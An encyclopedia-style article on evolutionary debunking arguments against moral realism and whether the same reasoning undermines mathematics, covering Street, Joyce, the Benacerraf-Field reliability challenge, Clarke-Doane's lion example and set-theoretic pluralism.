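# Moral debunking and the comparison with mathematics

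## Moral debunking, the reliability challenge and the appeal to mathematics

An evolutionary debunking argument is an argument that the evolutionary origin of a class of beliefs gives us reason to stop holding them, or to reject realism about their subject. Realism about a subject is the view that some of its claims, read at face value, are true independently of human minds and languages. Debunkers usually target morality. They argue that natural selection would have given us much the same moral beliefs whether or not they were true, so we should not trust them as beliefs about facts that hold independently of us.

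A common reply to the debunker appeals to mathematics. Numbers cause nothing and nobody has ever seen one, yet few people think we should stop believing that 7 is prime. If the debunker's reasoning would also discredit arithmetic, the reasoning is probably flawed. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument. It connects two literatures that developed largely separately, metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether we can know them) and the philosophy of mathematics. In the philosophy of mathematics, Paul Benacerraf and then Hartry Field raised a similar worry about numbers without relying on evolution.

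### The debunking argument

Gilbert Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977) set the pattern for moral debunking arguments. In his example, you turn a corner, find a gang of youths setting fire to a cat, and immediately see that this is wrong. Harman asks whether your reaction comes from the actual wrongness of the act or only from a moral sense that your upbringing gave you. He contrasts this case with one from physics, as the Pomona College course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* explain. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks that a proton has gone by. The best explanation of that observation includes a proton. The best explanation of your thought about the cat includes only your belief that cruelty to animals is wrong, and whether it really is wrong makes no difference to that explanation.

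Nicholas Sturgeon disagrees, and holds that moral facts do explain things. Anyone who says that a regime fell because it was unjust is using a moral fact to explain its fall. A realist might also hope that moral truth plays an earlier role, by helping to explain why people bring up their children as they do.

Sharon Street and Richard Joyce try to rule out that hope by appealing to natural selection. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) points to judgements found across cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, or that we have reason to repay a kindness. Creatures with the opposite values would have neglected their young and left few descendants. Street claims that selection worked on older and simpler inclinations, like a chimpanzee's pull towards helping another that has groomed it, rather than directly on full moral judgements,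 which people learn and argue about. These inclinations then influenced the judgements we came to make. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males kill cubs that are not their own, our considered views about killing the young would presumably be different. Street admits that this account is speculative, and her argument depends on its being roughly right.

The realist then has to say whether these selective pressures had any relation to the independent truths about value. If they had none, Street argues, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You might arrive, but only by luck. Careful reflection won't solve the problem, because when we reflect on our values we test some of them against others, and the same pressures have distorted them all.

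The other possibility is that there was a relation, and that our ancestors did well because they could grasp truths about value. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis, but considers the adaptive link account a better one. On that account, the judgement that I should help someone who helped me works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. It connects a situation with a response that aids survival, whether or not the judgement is true. Street finds this account simpler and clearer, and thinks it explains more about why we make these judgements and not others.

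In *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* (2016), the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane, a central figure in the comparison with mathematics, quotes and criticises a starker picture from Joyce. Roughly, Joyce imagines one world that contains real categorical requirements, demands that bind people whatever they want, and another that contains none. He holds that natural selection will produce creatures who make moral judgements in both. In later work, he concludes that moral beliefs lose any benefit of the doubt we had given them once we have a confirmed account of their origins that never presupposes their truth.

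The common core of these arguments looks like this:

1. Natural selection has had a large influence on which moral beliefs we hold.
2. The best explanation of that influence does not assume that any of those beliefs are true.
3. If moral realism is correct, the moral truths do not depend on our beliefs or attitudes.
4. So, if moral realism is correct, a match between our moral beliefs and the moral truths would be a coincidence.
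5. If we learn that a match between our beliefs and the facts would be a coincidence, we lose our justification for those beliefs.
6. So, if moral realism is correct, our moral beliefs are unjustified.

Street and Joyce respond differently to this conclusion. Joyce thinks moral talk purports to describe categorical requirements, and so concludes that moral beliefs lose their justification. Street finds it far-fetched that most of our value judgements are mistaken, so she keeps the judgements and rejects realism. On the antirealist views she favours, truths about value depend on our own attitudes, perhaps on what we would accept after full reflection. Natural selection shaped those attitudes, so it is no surprise if our judgements roughly match those truths.

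Debunking arguments are meant to undermine moral beliefs rather than rebut them. Epistemologists call evidence rebutting if it is a direct reason to think a belief false, and undermining if it removes our reason to hold the belief without showing it false. Suppose a stranger tells you that the last train leaves at eleven. If you then see in a timetable that it leaves at ten, that rebuts your belief. If you learn instead that the stranger made the time up, that undermines your belief, though the last train may still leave at eleven.

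The move to line 4 looks like the weakest step. Even if the truth of our moral beliefs doesn't explain why we hold them, it doesn't immediately follow that nothing explains the match between those beliefs and the moral truths. We need to know what sort of explanation the realist must give, a question philosophers of mathematics have argued about for decades.

### From Benacerraf's problem to Field's challenge

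*Mathematical Truth* (Benacerraf 1973) sets two conditions for any account of mathematics. The first is that mathematical sentences should be true by the same standard as other sentences of the same form. "There are at least three large cities older than New York" seems to have the same form as "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17". (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.) The sentence about cities is true if enough large cities stand in the right relation to New York, so the sentence about numbers should be true if enough perfect numbers stand in the right relation to 17. The second condition is that whatever makes mathematical claims true must be something we can know to obtain.

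It is hard to explain both what mathematical truth is and how we know it. If mathematical truth were just provability from chosen axioms, we could know it by checking proofs, but we would still need to explain why provability amounts to truth. If mathematics is about numbers in the way that geography is about cities, mathematical claims are true in the ordinary sense, but it is mysterious how we know them.

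Benacerraf thought so because he held a causal theory of knowledge. On this theory, Hermione knows that the black object in her hand is a truffle only if the fact that it is a truffle helps to cause her belief. But numbers, as usually conceived, are outside space and time and cause nothing. The logician Kurt Gödel had compared our grasp of sets to perception, because the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true". Benacerraf replied that we have at least the start of an account of how the mind connects with the objects it perceives, but no such account for sets.

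Hardly anyone accepts the causal theory now. *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (Goldman 1967), which introduced it, limited it to empirical claims, and it does badly even with those. We know general truths, such as that all electrons carry the same charge, although we have interacted with very few electrons, and we know about events too far away to have affected us. Benacerraf hoped we could infer general laws from nearby cases, but most philosophers, including Goldman, eventually gave the theory up for reasons unconnected with mathematics.

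The worry survived because Field restated it in 1989 without relying on any theory of what knowledge is. Field grants the realist that mathematical objects exist, that the standard theories describe them correctly, and that we may have good reasons to believe in them, such as their initial plausibility or the apparent need for them in science. Field then asks for an explanation of how our beliefs about such remote things "can so well reflect the facts about them". If it appears impossible in principle to give one, Field says, this tends to undermine the beliefs, whatever reasons we had for them. This is the reliability challenge, also known as the Benacerraf-Field problem or the access problem.

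*A Platonist Epistemology* (Balaguer 1995) quotes a helpful analogy from Field. Suppose someone claims that nearly all of their beliefs about daily life in a remote village in Nepal are true, although no mechanism exists that could explain this. We can add that they have never been there and get no news from anyone who has. We would not need a theory of knowledge to doubt this claim. We would look for a hidden channel of information, and if we became convinced that there couldn't be one, we would stop believing that the person was so reliable.

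Field's demand is fairly modest. A belief would be undermined if the explanation appeared to be impossible, but we do not need to have it already. People reasonably trusted their eyes long before anyone could explain how vision works.

The reliability challenge differs from the old sceptical problem of proving that we are not dreaming. Clarke-Doane stresses that no explanation of perception would satisfy someone who suspects that we are brains in vats, because it would rely on biology and physics, which themselves rest on perception. But if we assume that our perceptual beliefs are mostly true, we can sketch how light carries information to the eye and why evolution would favour animals that see well. Field allows the mathematical realist the same kind of assumption about mathematical beliefs, but doubts that the realist can then give a similar account of their reliability. Balaguer, who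 defends the existence of mathematical objects, accepts these terms and holds that the challenge is interesting only if it raises a problem for mathematics that perception doesn't share.

Clarke-Doane argues that the reliability challenge arises for any body of truths that do not depend on human minds and languages and with which we have no causal contact, whether or not they involve objects as strange as numbers. Moral realism requires no such objects, only people and actions, and descriptions of them such as "wrong" and "obligatory". But a realist about wrongness still has to explain why our beliefs about it tend to be correct. The challenge therefore carries over to ethics, and Clarke-Doane regards evolutionary debunking arguments as, in the relevant respects, versions of it. Street and Joyce add a specific account of where our moral beliefs came from.

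### Sensitivity and safety

Topey (2020) notes in *Realism, reliability, and epistemic possibility* that philosophers still disagree about what would count as explaining our reliability. Much of the debate concerns two ways in which a true belief can be secure.

A belief is sensitive if we would not have held it had it been false. When you look at the kitchen table and believe that there is a cup on it, your belief is sensitive, because if the cup had not been there, you would have seen an empty table and not formed the belief. But a conceited singer who believes that last night's performance went well, and would have believed so however it went, has an insensitive belief even if the performance was good.

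A belief is safe if we could not easily have gone wrong by forming beliefs as we did. A belief about the time is safe if we read it from a reliable clock, but not if we read it from a stopped clock that happens to be right, because we could easily have looked a few minutes later and been wrong.

Joyce's two worlds seem to show that moral beliefs are insensitive, since we would have them even if there were no moral truths. But philosophers usually take the most basic moral principles, like the truths of arithmetic, to be necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise. On the standard account of "if it had been the case" statements, one with an impossible supposition is automatically true. Any belief in a necessary truth, whether moral or mathematical, then counts as sensitive, however we came by it. Field replies that we can talk sensibly about what would follow if some axiom were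 false, and that even if we couldn't, we would still need to explain why our beliefs match the facts.

The necessity of a truth does not guarantee that our belief in it is safe. Although a necessary truth could not easily have been different, our beliefs about it perhaps could have been. The evolutionary evidence does not clearly settle whether our moral beliefs could easily have been different. Street's lion example suggests that creatures not so unlike us could have ended up with other values. But if selection pushed our ancestors strongly towards the values we have, we could not easily have ended up with others. Clarke-Doane argues that the debunker's own account would then support the safety of our core moral beliefs, provided they are true.

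### Companions in guilt

The phrase "companions in guilt" comes from J. L. Mackie, who argued in 1977 that moral judgements are attempts to state facts, but that there are no such facts. He remarked that an opponent's best move was to look for such companions. The comparison with mathematics is much older. In the eighteenth century Samuel Clarke likened someone who denied that we should save an innocent life to someone who understood geometry but denied its plainest results.

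Cowie and Rowland, in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the strategy, illustrate it with disagreement. Suppose someone argues that there are no moral facts because people disagree so widely about morality. People also disagree about whether the Earth is thousands or billions of years old, and there is obviously a fact about that. So disagreement can't be enough to show that there are no facts. With mathematics as the companion, and debunking as the argument to resist, the reasoning runs:

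1. If the debunking argument undermines our moral beliefs, the same reasoning undermines our mathematical beliefs.
2. That reasoning does not undermine our mathematical beliefs.
3. So the debunking argument does not undermine our moral beliefs.

Cowie and Rowland call the first premise the companionship claim. It is true only if mathematics also has the feature that causes trouble for morality. The second premise rests on what they call the costliness claim, that we would lose too much by giving up the companion, which here is mathematics.

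The strategy is attractive because the two sides can agree about arithmetic even if they disagree about everything in ethics. Cowie (2018), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, describes its limits. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't show which premise of the debunking argument is false or explain how we know moral truths.

A more serious limit is that parity can work in both directions. Keep the first premise and change the second:

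1. If the debunking argument undermines our moral beliefs, the same reasoning undermines our mathematical beliefs.
2. The debunking argument does undermine our moral beliefs.
3. So the same reasoning undermines our mathematical beliefs.

Both arguments are valid. To choose between them, we have to decide whether we are more confident in our mathematics or in the case against morality. Cowie observes that a sufficiently stubborn moral sceptic can accept the second argument's conclusion. Most people would sooner doubt a philosophical argument than doubt that 7 is prime, and if that were the choice, they would readily accept the first argument.

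But Field's own position shows that there is another choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, Field introduced mathematical fictionalism, the view that there are no mathematical objects. On this view, the claim that there is a prime number between 5 and 10 is false if taken literally, because there are no numbers. Field still does mathematics, and explains its value by its usefulness. So a philosopher can accept that the reliability challenge defeats realism about mathematics without giving up anything that mathematicians do, much as Street gives up moral realism and keeps her values. (Others keep the numbers and adopt pluralism, on which rival mathematical theories are each true of a different part of reality.) The claim that we would lose too much by accepting the challenge looks strong if we would lose arithmetic itself,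 but a good deal weaker if we would lose only the belief that numbers exist independently of us.

Many debunkers reject the companionship claim, so they never weigh that consequence. Joyce, for example, thinks that we cannot explain why believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors without assuming that 1 + 1 does equal 2.

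## Whether evolution explains belief in 1 + 1 = 2 without its truth

Joyce's argument depends heavily on this claim. In a footnote, he grants that if his reasoning also showed that we are unjustified in believing that 1 + 1 = 2, this would reduce the reasoning to absurdity. He accepts that natural selection may have given us an inbuilt faculty for simple sums. But in the passages that Clarke-Doane (2015) examines in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Joyce thinks that we can explain why believing they should return favours benefited our ancestors without supposing that they really should, whereas we can't explain the benefit of believing that 1 + 1 = 2 without supposing that it is true. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong likewise claims that evolution can explain our beliefs about right and wrong whether or not any moral facts exist.

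### The lions

In *Morality and Mathematics* (2012), Clarke-Doane argues that the evolutionary challenge to moral realism is equally a challenge to mathematical realism. The central example concerns two of our ancestors, one who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 and another who believes that 1 + 1 = 0. There is exactly one lion behind a bush on the left and exactly one behind a bush on the right. The first ancestor concludes that there are two lions and stays hidden. The second concludes that there are none, walks out and gets eaten. It is natural to say that the first ancestor did better because 1 + 1 really is 2.

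But what kills the second ancestor is a fact about lions. If we read "1 + 1 = 2" at face value, as realists do, it is about numbers: adding the number 1 to itself gives the number 2. The fact that matters behind the bushes is different. Let L stand for "is a lion on the left" and R for "is a lion on the right". Then:

If exactly one thing is L, exactly one thing is R, and nothing is both, then exactly two things are L or R.

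Logicians can express "exactly one" and "exactly two" without referring to numbers. In the notation below, ∃x means "there is something, x, such that", ∀z means "everything, z, is such that", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then".

- Exactly one thing is L: ∃x (Lx ∧ ∀z (Lz → z = x))
- Exactly one thing is R: ∃x (Rx ∧ ∀z (Rz → z = x))
- Nothing is both: ¬∃x (Lx ∧ Rx)
- Exactly two things are L or R: ∃x ∃y (x ≠ y ∧ (Lx ∨ Rx) ∧ (Ly ∨ Ry) ∧ ∀z ((Lz ∨ Rz) → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

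The first three lines together imply the fourth. This is a truth of first-order logic, the basic logic that generalises about things but not about their properties. It holds whatever L and R stand for, and someone who thinks there are no numbers can accept it.

Facts about logic and lions seem enough to explain why believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors survive. If there is a lion on each side, there are two lions, and two lions are dangerous. Suppose, if we can, that 1 + 1 had been 0 while logic and the lions stayed the same. There would still have been two lions, and an ancestor who believed, now falsely, that 1 + 1 = 2 would still have stayed hidden and survived. So selection would have favoured the belief whether or not it was true, which is what debunkers say about our moral beliefs.

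Joyce has replied that he can hold that an explanation in terms of first-order logic presupposes the truth of our ancestors' arithmetical beliefs. Clarke-Doane cannot see what this means, since truths of arithmetic are surely not truths of first-order logic. Joyce could perhaps say that our ancestors' beliefs were only about how many lions or berries there were, and never about numbers. Clarke-Doane points out that evolution most clearly supports beliefs of that kind. But then evolution hasn't yet explained our beliefs about numbers, which are the ones the realist has to defend. Joyce also calls the arithmetic example a passing illustration that he can do without, which is hard to reconcile with his footnote.

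Humans and many other animals have an evolved ability to detect how many things are in front of them. De Cruz (2016), in *Numerical cognition and mathematical realism*, argues that the way this ability works favours, at first sight, realism about numbers. De Cruz (2019), in *Animal cognition, species invariantism and mathematical realism*, adds that the ability is remarkably similar across species, whereas the simple forerunners of moral belief differ. This is a real difference between mathematics and morality, but we would also expect the similarity across species if Clarke-Doane is right that the useful facts are logical ones, because the fact that there are two lions nearby is the same for a baboon as for a human.

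### Whether facts about lions are general enough

Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong raised a different objection in 2012. A fact about lions may explain why believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors when lions were nearby. But the belief also helped them with cliffs and everything else they had to count, and no fact about lions explains that general advantage. The obvious candidate for what all these cases have in common is the fact that 1 + 1 = 2.

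Clarke-Doane considers several replies in *Debunking Arguments*. One is to move to second-order logic, which also generalises about properties. We can then say that for any properties F, G and H, if exactly one F is G, exactly one F is H, and no G is H, then exactly two Fs are G or H. This covers both lions and cliffs without mentioning numbers. Clarke-Doane admits that many philosophers find our knowledge of second-order logic about as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic. The reply still works against Joyce, who claimed that we have to assume the truth of the arithmetical belief itself. It is less useful to anyone who hoped to explain the belief using only truths that raise no such puzzle.

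Another reply turns the statement about L and R into a schema, a sentence with blanks in it, by leaving open what the letters stand for. Each way of filling in the blanks gives a truth of first-order logic, such as one about lions or one about cliffs, so we never have to generalise about properties. This looks like the best reply, because natural selection works through particular occasions. Our ancestors met particular lions and cliffs, and the general advantage of a belief is just the sum of its advantages on those occasions. The critics can say that a long list of separate explanations leaves out what they have in common. But the fact that 1 + 1 = 2 doesn't supply this by itself either, because it implies nothing about lions until we add a principle that connects numbers with the things we count.

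Clarke-Doane also mentions principles about parts and wholes, but does not develop the idea. Those principles have the advantage of concerning physical things, but philosophers disagree about them too.

### If the facts had been different

The lion example requires us to suppose that 1 + 1 might have been 0, and a realist may refuse to do so. Clarke-Doane's 2012 paper needs the supposition because it takes the claim that we were "selected to have true moral beliefs" to imply that if the moral truths had been very different, our ancestors would have benefited from having correspondingly different beliefs. The philosopher Michael Ruse denies this implication, using a pair of imagined worlds much like Joyce's. This amounts to the charge that our moral beliefs are insensitive, in the sense introduced earlier.

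If the truths in question are necessary, the standard semantics blocks this charge, but only on a technicality. To decide whether a match would have lit if you had struck it, we check the possible situations in which you strike it that are most like the actual one. If there is no possible situation in which 1 + 1 = 0, there is nothing to check, and any claim about what we would have believed if 1 + 1 had been 0 is automatically true. It is true that we would not have believed that 1 + 1 = 2, and also true that we would still have believed it. So the belief counts as sensitive, but we learn nothing from this about how we came to have it.

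Joyce compared our situation to learning that someone had slipped us a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. As Clarke-Doane notes, the comparison breaks down because Napoleon could have won, and anyone who had taken the pill would still have believed that he lost. If cruelty is necessarily wrong, however, there is no possible situation in which we believe it is wrong and it isn't.

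Particular moral judgements can be sensitive in a more substantial way. If Bush's invasion of Iraq had not been wrong, it would have been different in some non-moral respect, and we would presumably have judged it differently. So the dispute is about basic principles, which state the conditions under which an act is wrong. A debunker could deny that these principles are necessarily true. But the belief that they are necessary has much the same initial standing as the principles themselves, so the debunker would need an argument against it. Debunkers have usually granted that the principles are necessary.

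Joyce himself observes that natural selection could safely hard-wire a belief that 1 + 1 = 2, because the sum will never change. Dogramaci (2022), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Our Reliability*, applies the same thought to morality. In the paper's example, creatures can survive only by getting into a cave, and the boulder at the entrance moves only for those who say "open sesame". Creatures born with a tendency to say it don't have to notice anything about the cave. In the same way, creatures born with a tendency to believe certain necessary truths are reliable about them without having to detect them. Dogramaci accepts that how we came to have the right tendency, rather than some other one, is a harder question.

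Debunkers usually respond that we can make sense of the moral truths being different, even if they could not have been different. Street says that, as a purely conceptual matter, they might have been anything. We could then extend the standard semantics to include impossible worlds, which are situations that could not have obtained but that we can still reason about. Our moral beliefs then look insensitive again, and so do our mathematical beliefs, as Field has said.

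But once we allow impossible cases, insensitivity also counts against beliefs that no debunker wants to give up. Some metaphysicians hold that there are no chairs, only atoms arranged in the shape of a chair. Suppose they are wrong, and atoms arranged in that way necessarily compose a chair. If, impossibly, they had not, we would have had the same experiences and would still have believed in chairs. Our belief that such atoms compose a chair is therefore insensitive in this extended sense, yet that is no reason to doubt that you are sitting on one. The same reasoning makes beliefs about fires, predators and cliffs insensitive, though Street explicitly says that her argument does not threaten them. Clarke-Doane used insensitivity in 2012 to extend the debunker's challenge from morality to mathematics, but concluded in later papers that insensitivity cannot be what undermines our beliefs in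 either subject.

### Leng's reply from Hume's Principle

Arithmetic may be more secure than this suggests, even in impossible cases. Leng argues in *Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume's Principle* that we cannot coherently imagine 1 + 1 being 0 while everything about the lions stays the same. Hume's Principle is the claim that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs if and only if we can pair the Fs with the Gs one to one, with none left over. Leng takes it to be part of our concept of number. Even people who deny that there are numbers can agree that nothing would count as the numbers unless it satisfied the principle.

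Together with the usual definitions of 0, 1, 2 and addition, the principle ties the sum to the lions:

1. If there is exactly one lion behind each bush, the number of lions behind the left bush is 1, and so is the number behind the right bush.
2. If no lion is behind both, it follows by logic that exactly two lions are behind one bush or the other.
3. By Hume's Principle and the definition of 2, the number of those lions is 2.
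4. Adding the numbers of two separate collections gives the number of the combined collection, so 1 + 1 = 2.

If 1 + 1 had been 0, one lion and another lion would have made no lions, so believing that 1 + 1 = 2 would not have helped anyone.

Clarke-Doane had argued that people who fully understand arithmetic have disputed even seemingly trivial claims, such as that every natural number has a successor. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger believes that numbers exist independently of us but rejects infinity of any kind, and so denies this claim. Such disagreement is awkward for Leng because the full version of Hume's Principle implies that every number has a successor. For any number n, there are n + 1 numbers from 0 to n, so n + 1 is also a number. Leng therefore uses a weaker version that applies only to collections we can describe without the phrase "the number of". This version covers collections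 of lions but not collections of numbers, so it does not imply that there are infinitely many numbers, and the argument about the bushes still works.

The argument works well against the supposition that numbers exist but behave differently. It is weaker against the supposition that there are no numbers, because people who deny numbers can accept Hume's Principle as a description of what numbers would have to be like. Leng sets this case aside because realists may deny that it is intelligible, and because the debunker's challenge would be more impressive if it granted that there are some numbers. But Joyce originally compared a world with moral requirements to a world with none. The closest mathematical parallel to the second is a world without numbers, where the lions would be just as dangerous.

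Morality has no equivalent of Hume's Principle. People can fully understand the word "good" and still disagree about any proposed rule for when something is good. But most philosophers accept that the moral supervenes on the natural, meaning that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some natural respect. Many regard this as part of our moral concepts. If so, to imagine that our children's lives were worthless, we also have to imagine some natural difference, and we can't assume that people in that world would have evolved the same beliefs.

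Leng admits that this gives the moral realist less protection. Supervenience allows the natural difference to be in the spin of some distant particle, which would not have affected evolution. The realist can reply that our children's lives matter because children can suffer and act for reasons, so a world in which they didn't matter would have to be very unlike ours. This reply seems fair if the realist may assume some moral truths, as Field's challenge allows. But it depends on a substantive view about what gives a life its worth, whereas in arithmetic we need only the concept of number.

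Matthew Bedke thinks this whole approach misses the debunker's point. Bedke would have us ask whether, for all we know, our moral beliefs might be false in the actual world, and whether the explanation of why we hold them would be the same if they were. Supervenience doesn't help answer these questions, because the natural facts are already fixed. Leng suspects that too many beliefs would fail this test, including our beliefs about chairs, but agrees that debunkers may really be worried about an unexplained match between belief and fact. If so, the challenge is essentially Field's, and what we would have believed in some other world doesn't matter.

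### Mathematics in science

Even if evolution can explain our arithmetical beliefs without assuming that they are true, explanations in physics may still depend on their truth. Harman argued in 1977 that scientists typically use mathematical principles to explain the observations that support a theory, but never seem to need moral ones. W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam used the same fact to argue for mathematical realism. They reasoned that our best scientific theories refer to numbers and other mathematical objects, and we can't do without those theories, so anyone who believes the theories should also believe in the objects. Mark Steiner added that any causal explanation of our belief in the axioms of arithmetic will itself contain those axioms, as every scientific theory does. On this view, the truth of 1 + 1 = 2 helps explain why we believe it.

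Clarke-Doane grants all this for the sake of argument but replies that it at most justifies our mathematical beliefs. It doesn't explain their reliability, which would require showing how they come to match the facts. The success of physics may well give us a reason to believe in numbers, but Field already allowed that we might have such reasons when he posed his challenge. Mark Colyvan has argued that Quine already met the challenge, because we test our whole system of beliefs, mathematics included, against experience. Field objects that nobody has given even a clear sketch of how these experiences could be reliable symptoms of facts about mathematical objects.

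Suppose, in Field's example of the Nepalese village, that travellers come back and confirm everything you were told about it by someone who has never been there. You now have an excellent reason to believe those reports, but you still have no idea how the person got them right, and may well find it stranger than before. Logic is another example. Every explanation implies every logical truth, so if we could explain our reliability just by giving an explanation of our beliefs that implies they are true, we could explain our reliability about logic with no work.

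Harman's contrast does favour mathematics when the question is whether our beliefs are justified. It is hard to be a realist about science without being one about mathematics, but not obviously hard to be a realist about science without being one about morality. This support doesn't extend to all of mathematics, however. Quine dismissed the higher reaches of set theory, which science doesn't use, as "mathematical recreation". Nor does the contrast support Joyce's claim that learning how our moral beliefs evolved takes away their justification. If we are justified in believing only what figures in the best explanation of our observations, then our moral beliefs never had any justification to lose.

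Paul Horwich has defended a more careful version of the contrast in response to Clarke-Doane's later book, also called *Morality and Mathematics*. According to Clarke-Doane's (2024) *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, Horwich accepts that a mathematical theory does not gain empirical support just by being indispensable to an explanation. The theory must also describe something physical, as the geometry of general relativity describes spacetime. Ordinary mathematics often meets this condition. Horwich thinks nobody has ever established standards of justification for ethics, presumably because moral truth has no practical importance.

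Clarke-Doane answers that modern physics gives us no useful way to separate the physical from the mathematical. The Standard Model of particle physics attaches an extra "internal" space to each point of spacetime, and charged particles curve these spaces and respond to their curvature. Even if we call the internal spaces physical, it is no easier to explain how our beliefs about them could be reliable than to explain how our beliefs about numbers could be.

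This reply works against the idea that physical application removes the problem of reliability. It does much less to show that moral beliefs and geometry have comparable support, and Horwich's claim was about support. But Joyce was arguing that our moral beliefs lose whatever justification they had once we can explain them without assuming that they are true. The moral realists he mainly has in mind already accept that science does not need moral truths, and they have never defended their view by claiming that it does.

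## Set-theoretic axioms and moral principles in Clarke-Doane's book

Clarke-Doane's book *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) defends two theses. The first is that no argument about knowledge or justification gives us grounds to be realists about mathematics but not about morality. The second is that one realism could still be true without the other, because questions about what to do differ from mathematical questions in a way that has nothing to do with how we know the answers. In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, Clarke-Doane (2024) points out that the first thesis threatens naturalism, which usually combines realism about science, including mathematics, with antirealism about morality.

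The book mainly compares moral principles with the axioms of set theory, the theory of collections. Mathematicians can derive nearly all of their subject from a short list of these axioms, but they have nothing more basic from which to derive the axioms. One of them, the Axiom of Choice, states that for any collection of non-empty sets with no members in common, some set contains exactly one member of each. If the other standard axioms are consistent, they remain consistent whether we add Choice or its denial, so they cannot settle whether Choice is true. Mathematicians agree about what follows from the axioms, but Clarke-Doane argues that this is agreement about logic. Utilitarians and their opponents can likewise agree about what follows from utilitarianism.

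### Which beliefs evolution makes safe

Clarke-Doane thinks the most promising way to understand Field's reliability challenge is as a demand that realists show that our beliefs are safe. A strong evolutionary explanation can help them do so. For example, the belief that our children's lives are valuable is safe if it is necessarily true and natural selection made it practically inevitable that we would hold it.

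In *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, Clarke-Doane sketches an argument that would extend this protection from simple mathematical beliefs to whole theories:

1. Our core mathematical beliefs are safe, because evolution made them inevitable.
2. Our mathematical theories give the best systematic account of those beliefs.
3. Inferring the best account is itself a safe way of forming beliefs.
4. So our belief in the theories is safe.

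The lion example already cast doubt on the first premise. The second premise holds for only part of mathematics. One exception is the Continuum Hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Neither this claim nor its denial seems to belong to the best account of what we already believe, and realists typically decline to endorse either.

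We could also easily have found different axioms obvious. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins discusses the principle that a larger set always has more subsets than a smaller one. This is true of finite sets, because a set with n members has 2ⁿ subsets, but the standard axioms leave it open for infinite sets. Hamkins thinks we could easily have come to regard the principle as basic, and would then have found set theories that violate it as strange as some mathematicians now find those that violate Choice. Clarke-Doane concludes in *Objectivity and Evaluation* that if only one set theory is true, our beliefs about sets are not safe.

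Suppose there are ten mutually incompatible set theories, and we could equally easily have come to accept any of them. If exactly one is true, we had a 1 in 10 chance of accepting it. Even if we did, we could easily have accepted one of the nine false theories instead, so our belief is not safe. But if all ten are true, each of its own sets, we were certain to accept a true one, even though we are no better at detecting sets.

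### Full-blooded platonism and the Parallel Postulate

Balaguer proposed a view of this second kind as an answer to Field. According to his full-blooded platonism, every mathematical object that logically could exist does exist. So any consistent description mathematicians give describes something real, and they don't need any contact with it to get it right. Field agrees that this meets his challenge, since if mathematical objects were like this, "any view we had had of them would have been correct". A more limited pluralism would not do as well, because if only five of the ten theories were true, we would still have had an even chance of error.

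Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, explains that pluralists have to say that there are different set-like things, and that rival axioms are true of different ones. They can't just say that every consistent theory is true, because one consistent theory contains the Axiom of Choice and another contains its denial. Pluralists mean that each consistent theory correctly describes the sets it is about, which is surprisingly hard to state within set theory itself. This is a stronger claim than that every consistent theory has a model, a structure in which its axioms are true. Clarke-Doane, in *Set-Theoretic Pluralism and the Benacerraf Problem*, notes that the Completeness Theorem, a standard result in logic, already guarantees such models, and people who believe in only one true set theory accept the theorem too.

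Clarke-Doane thinks that we can treat the Axiom of Choice as we treat Euclid's Parallel Postulate. Suppose a straight line crosses two others, and the inner angles on one side add up to less than 180°. According to the postulate, the two lines will meet if we extend them far enough. In hyperbolic geometry, they may never meet. Koellner (2022), in *Truth in Mathematics*, recalls that the discovery of non-Euclidean geometries in the nineteenth century undermined the claim that Euclid's was the one true geometry. Physicists can ask which geometry fits physical space, but in pure mathematics, mathematicians have nothing left to dispute once they have said which kind of line they mean.

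Clarke-Doane calls a question objective if only one of the rival answers can be right. The Parallel Postulate question is not objective in this sense. This differs from mind-independence, because Euclidean and hyperbolic lines could both exist whatever anyone thought about them. Eklund objects that a question about Euclidean lines has exactly one right answer, as does a question about hyperbolic lines, so it is unclear what fails to be objective. The distinction is clearer in the case of two mathematicians who adopt opposite axioms, since neither has to be mistaken if pluralism is true.

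### Why Clarke-Doane exempts arithmetic

Some philosophers extend pluralism to arithmetic, but Clarke-Doane does not. The pluralist needs there to be a fact about which theories are consistent, and this is a fact about numbers. A theory is consistent if no derivation from its axioms ends in a contradiction. Logicians can code derivations as numbers, so the claim that a theory is consistent becomes the claim that no number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 from its axioms.

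Gödel proved that the usual axioms of arithmetic, Peano arithmetic (PA), cannot prove their own consistency if they are consistent. So if PA is consistent, we can add to it the claim that PA is inconsistent without producing a contradiction. A pluralist about arithmetic would have to accept that the resulting theory is true of its own numbers. PA would then be consistent according to one arithmetic and inconsistent according to another. There would be no single fact about which theories are consistent, and so no definite list of the theories that pluralists take to be true.

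Clarke-Doane makes this more concrete in a reply to the physicist Sean Carroll, who would treat mathematics without physical applications as a set of claims about what follows from what. He describes a computer that looks for a derivation of 0 = 1 from PA and stops if it finds one. We expect it to run for ever. But some models of PA contain extra numbers, larger than all the ordinary ones, and in some of these models the computer stops after a number of minutes equal to one of the extra numbers. Surely there is a fact about whether such a computer would ever stop, even if nobody builds it.

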